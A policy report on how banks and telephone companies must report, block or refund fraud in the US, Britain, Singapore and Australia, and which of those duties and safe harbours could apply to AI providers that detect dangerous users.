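The American regulations in eCFR's *Rules for Banks* require a bank to run a customer identification programme. The bank must collect a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account, and confirm their identity then or soon afterwards.

eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to report a transaction of at least $5,000 if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank must send the report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, within 30 days of noticing the facts, or 60 days if it has no suspect. If the crime needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone the police.

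The words "has reason to suspect" make this duty much heavier than the one on child abuse material. A bank can break the rule by missing something it should have noticed, so it has to monitor its customers.

In return, the law gives banks a safe harbour. A customer can't successfully sue a bank for reporting them or for not telling them about the report. The protection covers claims under any federal, state or local law or any contract, according to National Law Review's *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision?* (2018). Palmer Stoutt, a businessman in Puerto Rico, sued his bank for malicious prosecution, unlawful arrest and defamation. FindLaw's *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico* records that the trial court ruled for the bank because of the safe harbour. The appeals court agreed in 2003 and held that the bank did not have to show good faith. Another appeals court had required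 a good-faith suspicion in 1997, so the protection may depend on where the customer sues. Where there is no good-faith test, the protection is broader than the immunity for reports of child abuse material.

A bank that reports a customer may not tell them, or reveal that the report exists, even in response to a subpoena. This secrecy stops a money launderer from moving the funds. It also means someone whose bank reported them by mistake will probably never find out and can't correct the record.

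Police sometimes want a bank to leave a suspicious account open so that they can watch it. The U.S. Code (2020) gives banks that agree a separate safe harbour, and the police's written request must have an end date. An AI provider has no such protection if it leaves a dangerous user's account open because police asked.

Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, a law-enforcement agency with credible evidence against someone can have FinCEN ask thousands of financial companies whether they hold that person's accounts. The agency names the suspect, and the companies only have to look for a match. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects in the year to September 2025. These produced 64,259 matches, about nine per subject.

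Section 314(b) lets financial companies warn each other. Under eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, a company must register with FinCEN every year, check that the recipient has registered too, and keep what it receives secure. If it does all this, it is protected from liability for sharing the information and for not telling the customer. The recipient may use a warning to decide whether to open or keep an account, which is looser than Lantern's rule of separate review.

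Even with this protection, sharing remains a small part of the system. The number of registered companies rose from about 6,100 in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), to more than 7,200 a year later. Reports mentioning such sharing rose from 48,223 to about 65,480, but that was still only 1.4% of all suspicious activity reports. (Some companies may share information without mentioning it.)

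Until recently it was also unclear how far companies could share suspicions of fraud. FinCEN issued new guidance on June 12, 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* (2026) describes as a significant broadening. But Daniel Stipano, a former lawyer at a US bank regulator, told American Banker that the statute covers money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud itself, and that no court has tested FinCEN's reading of it (*Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). Banks therefore still can't be sure what their best-known information-sharing law protects, even after 25 years.

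The guidance lets a company receive warnings about people who aren't its customers. The scheme is voluntary, but Santangelo, Goldstein and Hendrix write in *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* that it remains to be seen whether bank examiners will expect companies to use it against fraud. If examiners do, a bank will find it harder to stay out.

### What investigators do with the reports

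Financial companies filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), also based on FinCEN data, gives 4.1 million for calendar year 2025. The different reporting years don't seem enough to explain the gap. Banks and credit unions filed 2.19 million of those 4.1 million reports.

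Official figures mostly measure how many investigations use the reports, so they don't show what share of the reports investigators use. At the criminal investigation arm of the IRS, the American tax authority, the main subject appeared in at least one financial filing in 88.6% of the cases opened in fiscal year 2025. But only 11.7% of investigations originated from a filing, and about nine in ten of those came from a suspicious activity report. So roughly one case in ten began because a bank or another company had reported someone.

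At the FBI, financial filings were linked to 47.6% of active investigations in its organised-crime drug programme and 15.1% in its international terrorism programme. Across the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists, the subjects of investigations appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that year, or 0.4% of the total filed. Hundreds of other agencies search the same database, so this figure doesn't measure the share of reports that proved useful. Still, the figures show how reports can matter in many investigations even if most of those filed are never useful.

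Two studies from outside FinCEN examined how law enforcement uses financial filings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies and estimated in 2020 that 72% had used the filings in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for American banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018 about their own reports. In 2017, these banks had reviewed about 16 million automated alerts and filed some 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

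That 4% probably understates how useful the reports are, because an investigator can read a report, or find it in a search years later, without contacting the bank. The banks also had an interest in making the duty look wasteful. FinCEN's 2025 survey probably overstates the reports' usefulness. In it, 91% of users called the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, but people who had given up on the database were probably less likely to answer, and FinCEN warns that a low response rate may limit what the survey can show.

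According to the IRS, teams in 94 federal court districts meet regularly to review the filings and pass leads to the right agency, without waiting for an investigator to search them. The teams seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years. A duty to report dangerous chatbot users would need similar teams to review the reports, and they would have to work much faster.

### Why high penalties can make reports less useful

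Banks have mistakenly reported people including Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate. Takáts (2006) mentions the case in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, which explains in economic terms why banks report too much. The government fines banks for missing money laundering but not for reporting innocent customers, so a bank that is unsure will report.

In a simplified version of his model, a bank checks each transaction and gets either a strong warning or a weak one. It will report even a weak warning when

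b × d × F > c

Here b is the chance that a transaction with a weak warning is money laundering, d is the chance that the government discovers unreported laundering, F is the fine for missing it, and c is the cost of filing a report.

Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the bank's check is right 90% of the time. A strong warning then means an 8.3% chance of laundering, and a weak one about 0.1%. Suppose also that the government discovers 5% of unreported laundering, a check costs $10 and a report costs $100. The bank's best choice then depends on the fine:

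| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $46,000 | Saves money by not checking | No reports |
| About $46,000 to $1.8 million | Reports strong warnings only | 8.3% |
| Above about $1.8 million | Reports everything | 1% |

In the last row, a report gives the police no more information than a transaction picked at random would. Takáts recommends lower fines, or a fee for each report so that needless reports cost the bank money. He also concludes that the fine should fall when a crime becomes more harmful, a conclusion most legislators would dislike. The government investigates a more harmful crime harder, which raises d, so a lower fine is needed to keep the bank from reporting everything.

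The model depends on the simplifying assumptions that the police learn only whether the bank filed a report and can't later reconstruct how suspicious the transaction looked to the bank. Real reports include a written description, so they don't lose all their value when banks file more of them, but a busy officer still has to read them.

The American evidence fits the model but does not prove it. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the yearly increase in reports from banks roughly doubled after 2001. Money-laundering prosecutions fell after peaking in 1999. But that peak came before FinCEN began levying these fines, although other penalties were already rising. Investigators also began to prioritize terrorism after September 2001, which could have reduced prosecutions regardless of what banks did.

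Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) provide a better test, using Italian data, in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*. They used a difference-in-differences analysis, comparing the change in reporting at banks after the authorities inspected them with the change at other banks, which removes trends that affect every bank. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This counts against the idea that any pressure on banks produces low-quality reports. It doesn't refute Takáts, because inspectors can also criticise poor reports, whereas fines for missed cases punish only the failure to report.

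Banks can also report too little. Gao et al. (2022) cite anecdotal evidence that criminals have "favorite banks", and present a model in which banks with weak revenues and more pressure to make a profit adopt laxer reporting policies. TD Bank, which paid most of the $1.3 billion in penalties that FinCEN imposed in fiscal year 2025, had failed to report large amounts of suspicious activity. So a regulator can't simply abolish fines. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting financial companies concentrate their efforts on higher-risk activity, which might reduce needless reports without removing the penalty for ignoring obvious crime.

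### Payment delays and refunds in Britain

British banks must normally get a payment into the recipient's account by the end of the next business day, according to the Treasury's memorandum, reproduced by Better Regulation. This leaves little time to question a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to send money. Since October 30, 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) have let a bank hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The bank may use the extra time only to make enquiries.

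The bank must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it by the end of the next business day, unless doing so would be unlawful. It must also cover any charges or interest the customer owes because of the delay, even if it was right to be suspicious. So the bank has to pay for at least part of the harm from a false alarm, which American reporting law doesn't require.

Earlier the same month, Britain began requiring banks to refund victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a payment. The victim's bank must normally refund an eligible victim within five business days, up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money pays half. The victim's bank can refuse if the customer was too careless, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. The rule doesn't cover international payments or payments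 to cryptocurrency exchanges. Britain was still the only country with such a rule in mid-2026, as Seers reported for Reuters.

The results look very different depending on the source, because each counts fraud differently. Payment Systems Regulator (2026) data include only claims that qualify for a refund. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, covers more kinds of payment and counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, counts a fraud when the victim sends the money.

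| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Qualifying losses refunded, October 2024 to March 2026 (Payment Systems Regulator) | 88%, or £316 million |
| Share of domestic losses refunded, qualifying or not (Frontier Economics) | 54% before the rule, 65% after |
| All losses reported by banks in 2025 (UK Finance) | £576.4 million, up 19% |
| Amount returned in 2025 (UK Finance) | £354.3 million, or 61% |
| Domestic losses by date of payment, first year of the rule compared with 2023 (Frontier Economics) | Down 21%, or £73 million a year |

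The 19% rise and the 21% fall can both be right. Victims of investment fraud may take more than a year to realise what has happened, so many claims that banks closed in 2025 were for payments made before the rule. UK Finance (2026) replied that counting by payment date misses recent frauds that victims haven't yet noticed. Frontier tried to correct for this by counting, in both periods, only frauds that victims reported within six months of paying. Its estimate is therefore weak evidence about frauds that victims take longer to notice, which are often the largest.

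It is harder to establish whether the rule caused the fall, because the rule applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. Frontier instead looked at which firms changed most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most, and some didn't cut it at all. A real effect would produce this pattern, because the worst firms had the most to lose under the new rule. But firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, and some were catching up on weak controls. Still, in an interview, one firm that had not previously joined the voluntary refund scheme called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new fraud controls.

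I would put it no higher than this: the rule probably reduced the fraud it covers, but its effect on all fraud is uncertain.

Losses from international payment scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, and some fraudsters may have switched to them because domestic payments had become harder to exploit. Frontier put the extra cost to payment firms at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole international increase, and also prevented slow frauds that had not yet come to light, the net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

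UK Finance's main complaint is that banks pay for frauds that begin on social media or by telephone. Some countries now place scam duties on banks and telephone companies together. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the British rules for December 2026.

### Two shared lists

Banks and other companies in Britain share suspected fraudsters' names through Cifas, a nonprofit that runs the National Fraud Database. Card companies have their own list for merchants, Mastercard's MATCH, which has quite different safeguards.

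| | Cifas National Fraud Database | MATCH |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds entries | Member organisations, including banks, insurers and phone companies | Acquirers, the companies that handle card payments for merchants |
| Grounds | Reasonable grounds to believe someone committed or attempted fraud, with evidence good enough to take to the police | A listed reason for ending the contract, such as fraud, a data breach or too many disputed payments |
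| Length of an entry | Up to six years | Five years |
| Correction | The member, then Cifas, then usually the Financial Ombudsman Service | Usually only the acquirer that made the entry |

Cifas members recorded more than 421,000 cases in 2024. Under Cifas's rules, members should treat an entry as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for automatic refusal. In practice, an entry can make it very hard to open an ordinary bank account, and many people find out they have one only when a bank turns them away.

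Complaints to the ombudsman, a free service for resolving disputes with financial companies, show where mistakes tend to arise. A typical case involves a young person whose account received stolen money. The ombudsman expects the bank to prove that the money was stolen and to have strong evidence that the customer knew it was or might be. It has ordered banks to remove entries when they could prove only that the money was stolen. These decisions don't give an error rate, but they show why outside review matters, since the bank had usually already rejected the same complaint.

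MATCH relies more on fixed rules. For example, an acquirer can list a merchant for excessive disputes if customers dispute more than 1% of its Mastercard sales in a month and the disputed payments total at least $5,000. A merchant can check those figures, but a small shop can meet both thresholds after one bad batch of goods, without any fraud. The entry includes the main owners, so it can still affect them at a new business.

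Mastercard does not verify the entries. It can penalise an acquirer that fails to list a merchant it should have, so acquirers have the same one-sided incentive as the banks in Takáts's model. American merchants who dispute an entry have no equivalent of the British ombudsman and may have to persuade, or sue, the acquirer that dropped them.

### Closing accounts to avoid risk

A bank that has reported a customer several times has to keep monitoring them, and may be fined if it misses something. If the account earns the bank little, closing it is the cheapest option. Britain's financial regulator recorded about 45,000 account closures in 2016–17 and more than 343,000 in 2021–22. The figures don't show how many of those customers had done anything wrong. A bank may also give a customer no reason for the closure because it fears revealing a secret report.

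Politicians took up account closures for a different reason, the concern that banks were refusing services to customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. In 2023 the British politician Nigel Farage obtained documents in which his bank, Coutts, had discussed his political views before closing his accounts. On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an order against such refusals, known as "debanking". It directed regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a reason to press banks about their customers, and to look for banks that had closed accounts on such grounds. In December 2025 a federal bank regulator announced preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had made inappropriate distinctions between lawful businesses.

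The American order addresses banks' motives but gives customers no new right to notice or reasons. Britain has instead changed the procedure for closing accounts. For open-ended payment contracts that customers sign on or after April 28, 2026, a provider must give 90 days' notice of closure, up from two months, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). It must also explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them. The rules make exceptions for suspected serious crime and for cases where an explanation would be unlawful, so customers whom a bank wrongly suspects of crime are the most likely to go without these protections.

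### What carries over to AI providers

Tim Marple's proposal for AI companies borrows banks' suspicious activity reports, which serve mainly as an archive. A report filed within 30 days can help an investigator trace money years later, but it is of little use if the customer plans to attack a school next week. The phone calls that banks must make in urgent cases are a closer precedent, but the published figures contain almost no information about how well those calls work.

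An archive of reports about chatbot conversations would intrude on privacy more than an archive of reports about payments. In fiscal year 2025, 464 agencies had access to the search tool for FinCEN's database of financial reports. If AI companies filed reports to a similar database, a novelist reported by one of them could appear in police searches for years without knowing it.

Payments are easier to judge than conversations because each payment has a sender, a recipient, an amount and a date, and a bank can compare it with what the customer usually does. Even so, the 19 banks in the 2018 survey filed reports on only about 4% of their alerts. Violent conversations are ambiguous and often come from unidentified users, so an AI provider should expect to dismiss an even larger share of its alerts or send the police many more mistaken reports.

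Takáts's incentive problem carries over to AI providers, and may be worse for them. Investigators discover only some money laundering, but after a mass shooting the police will almost certainly look for the killer's chats. Suppose a conversation has a one in 10,000 chance of coming before an attack, and a report costs the provider $100. If the police always find the chats afterwards, reporting costs less than staying silent whenever the provider expects a missed attack to cost it more than $1 million. A single lawsuit over a death could cost more than that. So a provider might report such conversations even though 9,999 in 10,000 of them don't come before an attack, and even if it faces no statutory fine for staying silent.

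Providers can limit the damage in one way his model leaves out, by sending the relevant messages with a reviewer's assessment so that an officer can tell a serious report from a cautious one. But this discloses more of the user's private conversation than an alert alone would.

The British refund rule is a poor model for AI providers because it depends on losses that a company can measure and repay. A bank can see which payment went to a fraudster, but it is much harder to prove which chatbot wrote the message that deceived the victim, or that the fraudster couldn't have written it without help. Some harms, such as deaths, can't be repaid at all. Making providers liable for harm may still improve their controls, but the British results are evidence only about liability for financial losses.

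The payment delay is a more useful model. A provider can pause a customer's bulk messaging or access to a risky capability while someone checks, though it can't pause an attack that happens outside its system. The British rule would suggest a deadline of a few days, prompt notice with reasons, and compensation for losses the pause causes. A provider that copied the secrecy of American bank reports would have to hide from users the information they need to contest a mistaken ban.

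## What does the record of telephone companies show about duties to block fraud?

A decade ago, an American telephone company that blocked a call it believed to be fraudulent risked breaking the law, because its basic duty was to connect calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates these companies, has since permitted some blocking, protected companies that block legitimate calls by mistake, and required blocking in the clearest cases. The FCC's orders have shut down particular fraud operations. But the number of automated calls changed little between 2021 and 2024, while the amount of money people reported losing to phone fraud rose.

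### From permission to duty

Telephone companies had a duty to connect calls because a network is of little use if each company can choose whose calls to carry. Some companies had avoided completing calls to rural areas because those calls cost more. The FCC had therefore allowed blocking only in "rare and limited circumstances", according to its 2017 order, printed in the Federal Register (2018). In 2016 an industry group had asked the FCC when companies could lawfully block illegal robocalls, which are automated calls that usually play a recorded message.

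The 2017 order let telephone companies, or carriers, block calls that appeared to come from numbers that can't exist, numbers that no carrier holds, and numbers that a carrier holds but no customer uses. They could also block calls that appeared to come from a number that only receives calls, such as a tax helpline, if the subscriber asked them to. An honest caller has no reason to display any of these numbers. A carrier that blocked other calls could still be liable for failing to connect them. Critics objected that fraudsters would display different numbers. The FCC replied that blocking would still help, because a call that seems to come from the tax authority is especially likely to fool people.

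Two years later the FCC let carriers block many more calls by default, as long as customers could opt out. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2019) allowed carriers to use any "reasonable analytics" to identify unwanted calls. Its examples include large bursts of calls, calls that last only a few seconds on average, and numbers dialled in sequence. A carrier can detect all of these without listening to the calls.

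Carriers still worried about liability for mistakes, so the FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2020) created two safe harbours. One protects a carrier whose analytics block a wanted call by mistake. The other protects a carrier that blocks all calls from a company that fails to deal with illegal traffic within 48 hours of an FCC warning. Both cover only liability under the Communications Act and the FCC's rules, so they are much narrower than the protection for banks that report customers. A carrier loses both protections if it doesn't give blocked callers a way to complain.

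The first general duties came in December 2020. Under an order in the Federal Register (2021), carriers must help to trace illegal calls, act when the FCC notifies them of illegal traffic, and take effective steps to stop their own customers from making such calls. They must "know" those customers, but the FCC left it to each carrier to decide how. (In April 2026 it began consulting on specific identity checks.)

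Carriers must now also block the kinds of numbers that the 2017 order only allowed them to block. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) lets each carrier choose its own reasonable list of numbers, because some older equipment can't hold a long one. The FCC refused to add a safe harbour for this blocking because it knew of no carrier that had faced liability for it since 2017, so a clear permission seems to have been enough without one.

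In the same order, the FCC declined to require blocking based on analytics. A carrier must block a call if the number can't be genuine or the regulator has identified the traffic as illegal, but blocking is voluntary when the carrier has to judge for itself whether a pattern looks criminal. A carrier that lets a doubtful call through therefore has less to fear than a bank that misses a suspicious payment, and less reason to block honest callers to be safe.

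### What a blocked caller can do

A carrier that blocks calls must publish a contact point for complaints and handle them free of charge. Under the rules in eCFR, it must give a status update within 24 hours and promptly stop blocking a number if it finds the block was a mistake. Customers can ask for a list of the calls to their line that the carrier blocked using analytics in the previous 28 days, and the carrier must provide it within three business days. Carriers may not block emergency calls to 911.

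When analytics block a call, the carrier must immediately notify the caller by sending a code back along the line. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) required a single standard code on internet-based networks from March 2026. The code shows that analytics blocked the call, but not which pattern triggered the block. Fraudsters get the same notice and can try another number, but the FCC accepted this drawback so that honest callers could complain. The rules don't require carriers to publish how many honest calls they block, so outsiders can't work out an error rate.

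### What a signed call shows

Caller ID is easy to fake because the caller's own equipment can supply the number that appears on the screen. Congress passed a law in 2019 to make this harder, and most large carriers had to start signing calls by June 30, 2021, under technical standards known as STIR/SHAKEN. Signing works in four steps:

1. The carrier whose customer makes the call decides how far it can vouch for the number. Level A means that it knows the customer and knows the customer may use that number. Level B means that it knows the customer but can't confirm the right to the number. Level C means only that it knows where the call entered its network.
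2. The carrier writes a short record containing the caller's number, the number called, the time and the level. It signs this record with a secret cryptographic key.
3. The signed record travels with the call from carrier to carrier.
4. The receiving carrier looks up the signer's public certificate and uses it to check the signature.

If the check succeeds, the receiving carrier learns who vouched for the call and how strongly, and that nobody altered the number on the way, but not what the caller intends to say. A fraudster who rents a number through a shell company has the right to display it, so even a careful carrier may sign the call at level A.

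Carriers also vouch for calls when they shouldn't. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls falsely displayed the number of a local Democratic figure, yet the originating carrier, Lingo Telecom, had signed them at level A. Lingo paid $1 million to settle the FCC's case. According to its *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), the FCC has since proposed a standard penalty of $1,000 for each improperly signed call.

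A missing STIR/SHAKEN signature isn't good evidence of fraud, because the system doesn't work on older networks and a legitimate call may lose its signature by crossing one. Carriers can treat the signature as one signal among several, but the FCC's safe harbours don't allow them to block calls on that basis alone.

### Following a call back to its source

A signature can be more useful after a fraud than before it, because it identifies a carrier that investigators can question. Without one, they have to trace the call back through every carrier that handled it, since each may know only which company handed it the call. This process is called traceback. The trade association USTelecom runs the Industry Traceback Group, which first asks the victim's carrier where the call came from. The group then asks the company that carrier names, and so on until it reaches the carrier whose customer made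 the call or the one that brought it into the country.

Each carrier has 24 hours to answer a request to trace a call, not counting weekends and public holidays. A call that passed through six carriers could take six working days to trace. The deadline matters because carriers keep call records for different lengths of time, according to a 2023 order in the Federal Register, and if one carrier answers slowly, another may delete its records before the trace reaches it.

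Traceback starts from a particular suspicious call and uses records of who passed it to whom, so nobody has to search through customers' conversations. The group can't punish a carrier that ignores it, but it can report the carrier to the FCC. In June 2026 the FCC cut off SK Teleco, which had not adequately answered 16 traceback requests.

### A blocklist of companies

The FCC cuts off a company by removing it from the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public register that opened in 2021. Every company that carries calls must file its contact details, information about its owners and a plan for preventing illegal calls. The register held more than 11,000 filings in July 2026. Carriers may accept calls directly only from companies on the register, so they must all refuse calls sent directly by a company that has been removed.

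For most faults in a filing, the FCC first notifies the company and gives it a chance to correct them. If the company doesn't, the FCC orders it to fix the filing or explain within 14 days why the filing should stay. The FCC can remove the filing only after that. For wilful violations, the FCC gives a single notice with a 10-day deadline, which it proposes to cut to five days. After a removal, other carriers have two business days to stop accepting the company's calls, except emergency ones. The company can't file again unless two FCC bureaus agree.

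The FCC removed more than 1,400 filings from its Robocall Mitigation Database between January 2025 and July 2026, including 1,203 on August 25, 2025. Those 1,203 belonged to companies that had missed the deadline for new filing requirements, which took effect in February 2024. That December, the FCC had ordered 2,411 such companies either to update their filings or to explain themselves. A law firm's alert, *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025), described a removed company as "effectively disconnected from the U.S. phone network".

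So many of the removed companies asked to return that the FCC provisionally let some back to avoid disrupting service to their customers. The FCC's March order, *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2026), gave 35 of these companies a last chance to complete their filings. Its September order of the same title (2026) removed 14 of them again after at least five notices. Many companies had apparently ignored official warnings until their calls stopped, so a sender can't assume that a notice has been read.

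Both orders concern missing paperwork and contain no finding that the companies carried fraudulent calls. The March list even included Optus Networks, part of one of Australia's largest telephone groups. The number of removals is a poor measure of how much fraud the register has stopped, because honest companies can be careless with forms and fraudulent ones can copy a convincing plan from another company's filing.

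A different procedure applies to companies that carry illegal calls. The FCC sends a notice identifying the suspicious traffic and gives the company at least 14 days to investigate and block it. If the company doesn't, the FCC issues a provisional finding and allows at least another 14 days for a reply. It can then order the companies directly connected to that company to block all its traffic. The FCC issued such an order against Belthrough in March 2026, after Belthrough answered neither the notice nor the provisional finding. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) reports that the connected companies had 30 days to start blocking. The FCC also removed Belthrough from the register because it had promised in its filing to cooperate with investigations and had not done so.

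Companies that the FCC acts against can return under new names. The FCC linked One Owl Telecom, for example, to two companies it had already warned, which had shared staff, internet addresses and customers with One Owl. It also suspects that some people file for companies that don't yet operate, as spares in case they lose the first. It has asked whether to bar the owners and managers of removed companies and require companies to obtain a bank guarantee before they file. Automatic matching could catch some returning companies, but the FCC acknowledges that honest companies may also share an office, a supplier or a similar name.

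A removal can also hurt the company's customers, who may lose phone service through no fault of their own. The FCC has proposed requiring a removed company to warn them, and has asked how much time they need to find another carrier.

### Whether the rules have reduced fraud

The national figures are mixed. In the table below, the robocall estimates come from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, and the other figures come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency.

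| Measure | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Robocalls, including lawful ones | 50.5 billion | 52.8 billion |
| Complaints to the FTC about robocalls (fiscal years) | 3.4 million | 1.1 million |
| Reported losses to fraud that began with a phone call | $692 million | $948 million |
| Reported losses to fraud that began with a text message | $131 million | $470 million |

Complaints fell by about two-thirds. Carriers may have let fewer illegal calls through, but people may also have stopped answering unknown numbers or given up complaining. YouMail's total includes wanted calls such as appointment reminders, so it could hide a fall in fraudulent ones. The loss figures cover only what victims reported, and a few large frauds can raise them even if the number of victims falls. The rules applied across the country, so there is no group of unprotected customers for comparison.

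The best evidence that blocking works comes from a single operation. In 2021 a group selling worthless car warranties made more than five billion robocalls in three months. The FCC told carriers to stop carrying the group's calls in July 2022, and later reported that car warranty robocalls had fallen by 99%. It is hard to explain such a large drop so soon after the order unless the order caused it. Yet YouMail counted about 55 billion robocalls in 2023, more than in 2021, so increases from other callers evidently offset the drop.

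Losses to text-message fraud rose much faster than losses to phone fraud. Some fraudsters probably switched to texts as it became harder to get calls through, though text fraud might have grown anyway. The FCC has extended parts of its system to texts, and mobile carriers must now block texts that appear to come from numbers that can't be genuine.

Carriers can do very little about fraud on messaging apps, where encryption hides the content and the app's owner controls the accounts. Meta said in August 2025 that it had banned 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres over six months. It described one group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to write a first text message containing a link to WhatsApp, and then moved its victims on to Telegram. None of the companies involved could see the whole fraud. Singapore's rules on text messages didn't cover Apple's and Google's own messaging services,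 so in November 2025 its government ordered both companies to stop accounts on those services from posing as government agencies.

### Linked duties in Singapore and Australia

Singapore and Australia each impose duties on several industries under a single scheme. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on December 16, 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024). The framework covers phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a bank or other trusted organisation, obtains the victim's login details and makes payments the victim did not authorise.

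In Singapore, banks must pause high-risk transactions for 12 hours after someone sets up a new security token, alert customers to outgoing payments, and let them freeze their own accounts. After public consultation, the regulators added a duty to monitor for fraud, as Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement shared responsibility framework for phishing scams* (2024) notes. Mobile operators must reject texts that display an organisation's name unless they come through an authorised sender, and filter out known phishing links.

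Under the scheme Singapore's regulators proposed for scam losses, a bank that failed in any of its duties is expected to bear the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the mobile operator didn't, the operator pays. If both complied, the customer bears the full loss, according to Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023). This is much easier to apply than a rule based on how far each company contributed to the fraud, but a company that has met its required duties has little financial reason to do more. The four mobile operators said in a joint statement that they had already implemented their duties, according to Marketech APAC's *Singapore's major mobile network operators assures public of compliance*, so the scheme may have changed little about what they did.

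Australia's Scams Prevention Framework is broader and has much heavier penalties. ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, a page from the country's financial regulator, lists duties for banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. The government formally brought these industries under the law in May 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). Most of the duties don't begin until March 31, 2027, so there are no results yet.

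Australia's safe harbour is a useful model for protecting companies that take temporary measures. A company that suspects a scam can disrupt the activity for up to 28 days while it investigates, without civil liability, if it acts in good faith and proportionately. It must promptly reverse the disruption if the activity turns out not to be a scam. Companies must also report usable information about scams to the competition regulator, which can pass it on to other companies. The Australian Treasury (2026) was still consulting on whether the draft rules struck the right balance with privacy.

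| | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Banks, some payment firms and mobile operators | Banks, telephone companies and some digital platforms |
| Duties | A specific list for each industry | General principles, with detailed codes for each industry |
| Sharing powers | None in the framework itself | Reports to the regulator, which can share them |
| Safe harbour | None in the framework itself | Up to 28 days for proportionate action during an investigation |
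| Liability | Bank first, then mobile operator, otherwise the customer | Penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, and victims can sue |
| Status in late 2026 | In effect since December 2024 | Law in place; most duties start in March 2027 |

Australian victims will also be able to complain to an outside body, which the companies had to join by September 1, 2026. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026), the government has proposed refunding verified losses below A$3,000 automatically, without a full investigation. That would spare victims a long argument over which company was at fault, but companies would sometimes pay for frauds they couldn't have prevented.

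### How far AI providers resemble telephone companies

AI providers don't have the general duty to serve everyone that originally made it hard for carriers to block calls, and their contracts already let them close accounts. The permission and protection they lack are mostly for disclosing what a user wrote. Telephone rules offer little help with that, because carriers seldom need to know what is said on a call to decide whether to block it.

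To detect fraud, carriers look at where calls come from and how many there are. An AI provider can look for similar patterns in organised fraud, but a lone user planning a shooting leaves no such pattern. The provider would have to read the conversation, and nothing in it would be as conclusive as a phone number that can't exist. The FCC's blocking rules don't require carriers to make even much easier judgments.

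The register is a precedent for excluding companies, which have owners, addresses and usually some way to answer an official notice. The closest equivalent in AI would be a register of resellers and businesses that build products on a provider's model. The precedent applies poorly to individual users, who would have more private information at stake and fewer resources to contest a mistake. Even with companies, the FCC had to readmit some almost immediately because of the disruption, and it still struggles to recognise others when they return.

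The register also relies on a barrier in the telephone network, where a removed company can't reach Americans unless a listed carrier accepts its calls. AI has no equivalent barrier, because a reseller that every major AI provider has banned can download an open model and run it on its own computers.

Traceback might transfer more easily to AI providers. If a fraud came from a reseller's account, the AI provider could ask the reseller which customer had sent a particular request, without looking at anyone else's. But resellers, unlike carriers, have no duty to answer within 24 hours, and they may not have kept the records.

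## Which changes would bring duties and powers into line?

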